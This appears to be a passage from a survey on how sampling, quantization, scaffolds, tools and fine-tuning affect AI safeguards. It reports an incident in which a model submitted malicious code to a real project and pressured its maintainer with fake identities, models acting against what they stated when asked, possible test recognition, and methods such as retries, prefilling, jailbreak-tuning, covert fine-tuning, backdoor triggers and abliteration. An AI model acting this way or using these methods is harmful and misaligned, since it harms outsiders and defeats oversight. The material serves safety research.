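Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested retries on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. They sent 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The model gave no harmful answers on a single try, but with 100 tries per request, it gave at least one for 50 percent of the requests. For this figure, another language model rated the replies using the StrongREJECT score, which measures from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a reply complies. Refusals score 0, and Nguyen and colleagues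 counted any reply above 0.5 as a harmful answer.

The result depends heavily on the judge. A cruder check, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100 percent, partly because it accepted incoherent text. An informal manual review gave about 42 percent. Retries give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless replies as harmful would report a success for 63 percent of requests after 100 tries, even if the model never did anything harmful.

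The formula assumes that tries are independent and all have the same p. On a perfectly repeatable server at temperature 0, a thousand tries would all return the same reply. The value of p also differs between requests, so it is a mistake to put an average into the formula. For example, if 100 requests each have a p of 0.01, 100 tries at each will produce a harmful reply to about 63 of them. If one request always produces a harmful reply and the other 99 never do, the average p is still 0.01, but 100 tries at each will produce a harmful reply to only one.

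In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by estimating how p varies across requests. They try each request 100 times, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the results, and predict the success rate for 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that more tries can change which attack is more successful. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

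In their model, the share of requests that withstand N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, where α comes from the fitted curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this power law and proposes a distribution with fewer extremely resistant requests. If that distribution is right, extrapolating the power law to very large N could understate the risk.

Rate limits slow retries down but don't cap them. At 50 tries a day, a person facing p = 0.001 has a 5 percent chance of success on the first day and a 63 percent chance after 20 days. Monitoring can impose a cap. Suppose a monitor flags each try with probability q, regardless of the reply, and the company closes the account at the first flag. Even with no limit on tries, the chance of getting the harmful reply by then is

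p / (p + q − pq),

or about 9 percent for p = 0.001 and q = 0.01. With ten accounts, the chance is back up to 61 percent unless the company can link them. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer faces neither obstacle and pays only for the computation.

### Pre-written openings and quantization

Some software lets the operator write the first few tokens of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the three-token example, this amounts to setting the probability of "Here" to 100 percent. Controlling the first tokens matters because refusals tend to start the same way. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 harmful prompts, 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I".

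Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Unlike the other settings, it changes the weights slightly, by rounding them. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that earlier research found quantization can either weaken or strengthen refusal.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares small models with their 4-bit versions when the operator supplies zero, two or eight tokens of the reply. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests less often than the original in all three cases, though the difference was statistically significant only with zero and two tokens. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than its original. With no tokens supplied, the original Qwen model almost never complied, and the increase from quantization was small in absolute terms.

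The two models split the same way on harmless requests. The 4-bit Llama refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and the 4-bit Qwen2.5 refused fewer safe prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern with system prompts, which mainly changed how readily a model refuses rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. A company that tests the 16-bit model and then serves a 4-bit copy can't assume that the measured refusal rate still holds, or use another model's results to predict whether it will rise or fall.

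## What do tools and scaffolds add to what a model can do?

System prompts and sampling settings change what a model writes, while tools let that writing take effect without a person in between. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in its parameters, such as an email's recipient and body, and the scaffold carries out the call. If a chatbot without tools gives a customer the wrong account number for a supplier, the customer may notice before paying, but a model that can make bank transfers would send the money to the wrong account.

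Tools also give the model different decisions to make. A chatbot mostly has to decide whether and how to answer. An agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools, may be asked to pay a supplier and have to decide which of two suppliers called Morgan the user meant, whether the account number it looked up an hour ago is still right, and whether to ask before paying. A wrong decision could send money to the wrong account even though nobody made a harmful request, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this.

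### Counting the tool sets

If an operator can switch each of n tools on or off independently, there are 2^n possible tool sets. Ten tools give 1,024 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. If permissions also vary, so that each tool can be off, read-only or fully enabled, ten tools give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered 177,000 agent tools, which can form about 16 billion different pairs and more than 10^24 different sets of five. Most sets would be pointless or nearly identical to others, but an auditor doesn't know beforehand which differences matter.

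For some products, the developer can't list every configuration because users choose which accounts to connect. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. One subscriber may connect a nearly empty mailbox, and another a work account that receives invoices from strangers and can approve payments. Agents with the same email tool can therefore differ in what they can read and do. API developers used to make most of the choices about an agent's tools, but connected accounts give ordinary subscribers much of that choice.

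OpenAI can use mock mailboxes and shops to test kinds of accounts, but the actual configurations don't exist until users create them. A limit built into a tool would still apply to every configuration. If a payment tool rejects any purchase above $50, nothing in a user's mailbox can make the agent spend $60 in one purchase.

### When a scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can change a model's answers even without access to anything outside, because it determines what text the model receives. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing safe ones. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

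- ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The tools here were a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a worker), and has a final call combine the workers' answers.

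Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9 percent were safe when the models answered directly, 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences are within the 2 percentage points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. With map-reduce, 68.6 percent of answers were safe, 7.3 points lower than when the models answered directly.

The effects on individual models often differed widely from these averages. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but on the same items, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 Maverick 18.8 points better. A worker that never sees the user's opinion can't cater to it, which might explain Llama's improvement but not Opus's decline. The multi-agent scaffold also had a small average effect, but GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points over the four benchmarks and Llama 4 gained 3.8. A company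 that uses one of these models can't rely on the average to predict how a scaffold will affect that model.

The 7.3-point drop may partly reflect how map-reduce handled multiple-choice questions, which make up three of the four benchmarks. It usually lost the answer options when it split up a question. In a sample that Gringras checked, 75 of 150 original prompts contained options, but no more than five prompts at any worker position did. The workers therefore usually answered open questions, and the final call, which did see the options, had to match the workers' answers to one of them.

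Suppose a passage mentions a younger and an older job applicant without specifying which one forgot the interview, so the correct option is that nobody can tell. A worker that receives only the instruction to describe each applicant will return two descriptions. The final call may then pick one of the two people, which the benchmark counts as a biased answer. The results fit this explanation, since the score fell from 83.5 to 64.2 percent on the truthfulness benchmark but rose on the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options to lose.

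In a follow-up, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7 percent with options and 53.3 percent without. Truthfulness and bias scores were also about 5 points better in open form. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, since an answer key graded the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. Gringras also tested a scaffold that gave the whole question to each of three workers. On multiple-choice questions, it produced 772 good answers out of 1,100, the same number as the models gave without the scaffold.

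The headline figure is therefore poor evidence that map-reduce makes models more harmful, and mostly reflects how this version of map-reduce disrupts multiple-choice tests. Losing the answer options cannot have lowered the scores just by making the questions open, because open questions produced better scores than multiple-choice ones. The scores more likely fell because of how the scaffold split the questions and recombined the answers. A real product could lose context in the same way, for example if a user mentions an allergy and the worker that suggests a recipe never receives that part of the message.

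The reassuring result for the other two scaffolds is also narrow. Gringras scored written answers, and no scaffold gave the model access to anything outside the test. With ReAct, models called even the simple local tools in only about a quarter of the runs with complete records. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent with access to email or a bank account would do something harmful.

### Looking for unsafe tool calls

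Researchers have also built benchmarks for that question, and *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much three of them miss. Its program, SafeAudit, uses a language model to write new tests in two steps. It first lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might set off and looks for places where each could go wrong. An agent may silently choose one of several matches when looking something up, use an out-of-date value when acting, or fail to check afterward that the action worked.

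SafeAudit then turns each pattern into specific cases, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. One case might involve a startup's finance chief running payroll, and another a charity's treasurer paying out grants. The users are not malicious. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues generated 25 patterns with 20 cases each, 500 in all.

A new case might only repeat something the benchmark already tests in different words. To find out, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a rule for each benchmark case, stating what the agent must or must not do. They kept a small set of rules that together prevented all of the benchmark's unsafe outcomes. They then added the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time, reran the new cases after each addition, and dropped every case that another model judged safe. The uncovered rate is

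uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / all generated cases.

If 110 of 500 cases remain, the rate is 22 percent.

Chen and colleagues report uncovered rates above 20 percent for the benchmarks Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety across 12 environments. The rate rose as SafeAudit generated more cases. About 11 percent of the patterns it found were new, meaning the existing test suites had nothing like them for the same tools. The exact rates may not hold for current agents, because the main experiment used much weaker models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

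An uncovered rate of 20 percent means that a fifth of the cases SafeAudit wrote counted as uncovered. It doesn't measure how much of all unsafe behavior a benchmark misses, because nobody knows how much unsafe behavior is possible. A program that wrote harder cases would produce a higher rate for the same benchmark. The rate also depends on whether the agent obeys the rules. If the agent ignores a rule, a case can count as uncovered even though the benchmark tests exactly that mistake.

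The procedure can also make the rate too low, because an agent's behavior may vary from run to run and a single safe run removes a case. If an agent acts unsafely 90 percent of the time regardless of the rules, the case has only a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten reruns. The surviving cases are still useful because, if the judge is right, the agent acted unsafely under rules that had been enough to make it pass the whole benchmark.

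### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI staff tested seven models on a hacking exercise in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behavior severe.

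AISI describes several ways the configuration contributed. The staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and without it the agents could not have reached the project. The staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 did the same in some runs where it had the necessary instructions.

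The settings made the attack possible, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. But the other five models made no such attack in 44 runs with the same access, which suggests that the weights also strongly affected whether it happened.

AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the tested configurations, but some customers may come fairly close. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, without the safety classifiers built into the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. An invited customer who connects Mythos to the open internet is therefore running a setup closer to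 the one AISI tested than to the public product.

Testers can also be wrong about which configuration they are running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Auditors who recorded only the intended settings would have listed these runs as offline. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

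### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July run at AISI to find out why Mythos 5 attacked. They used compaction, a common scaffold feature. When the record of a long task no longer fits into the model's input, the scaffold has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

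The edits added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. An auditor who relied on those answers would have badly misjudged what the model would do.

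An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly range from about 3 to 31 percent. Such an instruction might have prevented most of the July attacks, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

The scaffold may also have passed on the model's own mistakes. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the model started from a false description each time it resumed work. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every replay, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the original wording was not necessary for the attack. The summary still recorded the steps the model had already taken toward the attack, which may have encouraged it to continue,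 much as the harmful histories did in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios.

Five other models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often continued the attack in replays where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. For some of the models, the mismatch between their answers and their actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

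The team then tested eight models on 100 new simulated hacking exercises, again with classifiers off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
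| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. If practical obstacles stopped GPT-5.5, a different tool set or an account the user has already connected could remove them. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

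These rates are for the models without their external safeguards. Turning the classifiers back on would presumably lower the rates, but none of these experiments measured by how much. Monitoring that relies on the model's written reasoning may help less than expected. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in one of the company's incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

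The simulation may have made some models attack more often and others less. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the attack rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 because the newer model behaved better or because it was better at recognizing tests. They still advise against dismissing an attack just because the model called its target simulated, since Mythos 5 had described the real maintainer that way in July.

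## Can a fine-tuning API keep customers from removing safeguards?

A fine-tuning API lets customers pay to have a model trained further on their own examples, for instance to write in a company's house style or sort claims by its rules. The customer sends the examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model, whose weights never leave the provider's computers. The provider therefore has several chances to stop a customer who wants a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. In published tests, the defenses used at these points have stopped older, cruder attacks more reliably than newer ones.

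### From upload to a working model

The customer starts by uploading a file of sample conversations, each with a user's message and the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

An automated check then scans the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is told which categories caused the failure. Otherwise training begins, and takes minutes to hours. Before the customer can use the new model, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with it and blocks it if harmful replies in the same four categories exceed an acceptable rate. Customers can't change these thresholds, and the categories don't include fraud or hacking.

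Once the tuned model is running, filters check the prompts it receives and the replies it gives. Microsoft turns these filters on by default and lets customers configure them for each deployment.

The checks sometimes block customers with ordinary data. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses complained that the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, even though an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

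According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used its fine-tuning service lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* still listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and several open-weight models as available for fine-tuning. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only by invitation. Google offers supervised tuning of Gemini models, and its sample code for preference tuning, in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

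### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, adjusts the weights so that the sample replies become more probable. For a prompt x and a sample reply made of the tokens y_1 to y_n, the software reduces the loss

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The loss is low if the model already gives every token of the sample reply a high probability, and high if it gives some tokens a very low probability.

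Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader, a program that scores answers, instead of sample replies. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies the grader and a set of prompts. The system samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the grader determines what the training rewards, a provider has to check it as well as the prompts. OpenAI offered this method only for o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

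Training all the weights is expensive, so Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many. The provider can store this correction separately from the original model, so keeping one for each customer takes little storage, and deleting one doesn't affect the others.

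### Why a little training can undo refusals

A model that refuses a dangerous request often already has the knowledge to answer it. In that case, fine-tuning only has to change how the model's replies begin. In the earlier example with three possible opening tokens, "Here" had a probability of 0.7 percent at temperature 1. If training lowers the score of "Sorry" from 6 to 3 and raises that of "Here" from 1 to 4, the probability of "Here" rises to 72 percent.

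Supervised training also acts most strongly on the tokens that the model considers least likely. If the model gives a token in a training example the probability P, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is P − 1. The slope therefore has a size of 0.993 for a token with a probability of 0.007, but only 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. In a compliant answer to a harmful request, the opening is unlikely, but many of the tokens that follow are already likely given that opening.

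Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared models with and without safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Models without safety training also gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the reply with a refusal phrase. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first tokens, fine-tuning removed fewer of the refusals. A provider can build that limit into its service because it runs the training itself.

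### From ten examples to jailbreak-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer harmful requests that it had previously refused. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites this result as a reason for better defenses. Microsoft also sets its minimum at ten examples, and its guide tells customers that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses, which may be true when teaching a new task but was not true of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

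Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards. As Fraser and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B gave more harmful replies on average after Qi and colleagues trained them on general-purpose instructions. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported a larger effect in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (December 2023). After training on harmless data, GPT-4 answered 81 percent of the harmful requests in the test.

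Providers have improved their checks since then. These 2023 attacks no longer worked when Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tried them again. Their paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025), introduces a stronger attack, which trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt. They tested it on five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of the last two), three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which they tuned through Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but the researchers got harmful examples past both screens. Google's Vertex AI had no such screen.

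*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report, gives scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and an open-weight DeepSeek model before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none had a StrongREJECT score above 6 percent. Afterward, all four scored above 80 percent. In the full paper, which used 60 harmful requests, the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning again reached scores of 0.8 or more on the 0-to-1 scale, while ordinary training on harmful examples brought GPT-4o only to about 0.35. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, although the researchers tried each only once per request.

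The attack is also cheap. A training job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of human work. Compliance with these requests was therefore reachable for a fine-tuning customer with about $50 and some expertise.

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, which would make an attack less useful. Murphy and colleagues checked for this with 570 questions from a general-knowledge exam. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, since StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a reply is. In the interim experiments, one version of the DeepSeek model scored above 93 percent even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers had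 become much worse. The scores are therefore better evidence that the models complied than that their answers would have worked. The tests all used written questions and answers, so they don't cover agents.

Murphy and colleagues shared their findings with some of the affected companies before publication to give them time to add safeguards. The paper doesn't report any replies. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning platform ten months later, but didn't give a reason in its notice.

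### Judging one example at a time

A screen that judges each training example separately can miss harm that comes from the combination of examples, and better classifiers can't fix this. If every example in a malicious file could equally well appear in an honest customer's file, the screen has to either accept the malicious file or start rejecting honest ones.

In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's API in which every training example, and every message later exchanged with the tuned model, was harmless on its own. They still obtained answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. They also built an improved monitoring system, which caught other fine-tuning attacks but missed this one.

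The demonstrated harm was limited because a choice among four options conveys only two bits of information, far less than a page of instructions. Murphy and colleagues describe their attacks as much more effective than such covert ones but easier to notice. That suggests attackers have to settle for less harm if they want to avoid detection, though neither paper proves that they always will.

### An auditor that sees the data and the model

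A provider can examine more than single examples, because it has the whole training file and both the original and fine-tuned models. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent that uses all three. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools, can read the training data, question both models, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which it can adapt to what it finds in the data. It then gives the training job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides which scores raise an alarm.

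Egler and colleagues audited eight attacks from earlier research, all of which had evaded existing defenses, and five harmless jobs. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm when the threshold was set to allow false alarms in 1 or 5 percent of the audits of harmless jobs.

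| Tools | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questioning and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questioning and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these with the adapted benchmark, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

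Without access to the training data, questioning the models detected very little. Some of the tuned models misbehaved only when a prompt matched a pattern from their training, like password-locked models that show a skill only when they receive the right string. Such a model could easily pass a general safety test after training, like the one Microsoft describes. An auditor that has read the training data can use it to work out which prompts to try.

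The 56.2 percent detection rate is uncertain because it depends on very few false alarms. The agent audited harmless jobs 100 times, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means a single false alarm. When the threshold allowed none, detection fell to 6.2 percent with the full set of tools but was still 45.3 percent with only the data, questioning and the adapted benchmark. It's therefore unclear which set is better. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless jobs, which can't represent the variety of honest customers.

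Even if the 1 percent false positive rate is accurate, it would create work for a large provider. If 10 of 10,000 training jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about 6 of them and about 100 honest ones. Someone would have to review every flagged job, and only about one in 19 would be malicious. If every audit had the same independent chance of detection, an attacker who submitted jobs from three separate accounts would get at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.562^3, or 82 percent. In reality, the chance depends on the attack, and three attempts would be no better than one if the agent always or never recognized it.

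Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error rate to cases in which harmless training had unintentionally weakened a model's safety and the agent had noticed. The customer has done nothing wrong in these cases, but the provider may still not want to serve the model.

### Damage that nobody intended

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after training GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

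The broad misconduct did not appear when the training conversations presented the insecure code as teaching material. Egler and colleagues used that dataset as one of their five harmless jobs. A screen that checks only whether code is secure would treat the datasets with and without the teaching context alike. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and tests without the trigger did not reveal its misconduct.

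Training on ordinary questions and answers can also make a model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated every training run five times with different random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe instructions. The share of these instructions that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case.

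The size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, training Llama on the same data with the same settings produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another. Repeated tests of a single model at temperature 0.7 also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider for tuned models than for the originals. If a provider blocked every model that scored above 0.78, the seed could decide whether a customer's job passed. A customer whose job failed after an earlier one had passed with the same data might reasonably suspect that the provider had changed its test.

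To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training on these raised harmfulness much less, which suggests that new content or formatting causes the harm, rather than the training process itself. Another possible explanation is that the models were not instruction-tuned to begin with. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to versions whose names lack the "Instruct" label that their makers give to instruction-tuned models. If the researchers used those versions, the models may have rarely refused harmful requests before the training, which may then have taught them to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Training on their own answers would have taught them less about following instructions. The variation between seeds is a problem for testers under either explanation.

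### The controls that remain

Vetting limits who can try an attack. OpenAI's service is closed to new organizations and Microsoft offers GPT-5 tuning only by invitation, so a stranger can't open an account just to remove a model's refusals. Vetting does little against an established customer with bad intentions or a thief who takes over an established customer's account. It also can't prevent honest customers from damaging safeguards by accident.

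Output filters are more useful, because the customer's training doesn't change them. Murphy and colleagues concluded in their interim report that a simple filter on the replies would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. But more harmful replies get past a filter once the model has stopped refusing. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of harmful replies. If the original model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and a tuned copy complies with 90 percent, the share of those requests that get a harmful answer rises from 0.05 percent to 4.5 percent. A filter that judges each reply separately would also miss the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues built, in which every exchange looks harmless.

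The provider can also switch off a tuned model or close the account, which is impossible once someone has downloaded the weights. This works best against misuse that takes many replies, such as a long fraud campaign, because the provider has time to notice. If the first reply contains all the instructions an attacker needs, cutting off access comes too late.

These controls make attacks harder, but none of them puts an upper bound on what a tuned copy might do. A provider can keep customers from removing safeguards this way by not offering fine-tuning. If it does offer fine-tuning, Murphy and colleagues recommend that it assess the model's risks as if the model will help with any request to the best of its ability. A small model that knows little about weapons or hacking could pass that assessment even if its refusals are easy to remove. A model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 probably couldn't,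 and a provider that let customers fine-tune it would be relying on filters and its choice of customers to prevent misuse.

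## Can open-weight models be made to resist modification?

A company that sells fine-tuning can reject a training file, filter the tuned model's replies or close an account. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Some researchers have trained models to keep refusing harmful requests after later modification, but outside testers have broken nearly every such defense. Others have kept dangerous material out of the training data, which looks more promising, at least for biology.

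### What holding the weights adds

People who download a model can run it without filters or monitoring. They can also read and change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between a prompt and a reply. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw, the developer cannot take the model back.

Some open-weight models can be misused with little or no modification. According to the US standards agency NIST, American and British government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques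 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. The comparison also partly reflects how the models are released, because Anthropic can run external filters on its own servers, while Zhipu cannot make people who download its model run them.

### Refusal as a direction

At each layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests shift this point in a consistent direction, and that refusals depend on the shift. Suppressing the activations along that direction makes a model much less likely to refuse but leaves most of its other processing alone, much as setting red to zero throughout a digital image leaves the green and blue values unchanged.

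Hobbyists call this technique abliteration. It needs no further training and can be made permanent by editing the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general-knowledge exam only from 68 to 67 percent. The single direction is a simplification, though. In a small Llama model, the activations for several harmful requests moved toward those for harmless ones, but the model still refused.

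### Prompts, edits and fine-tuning compared

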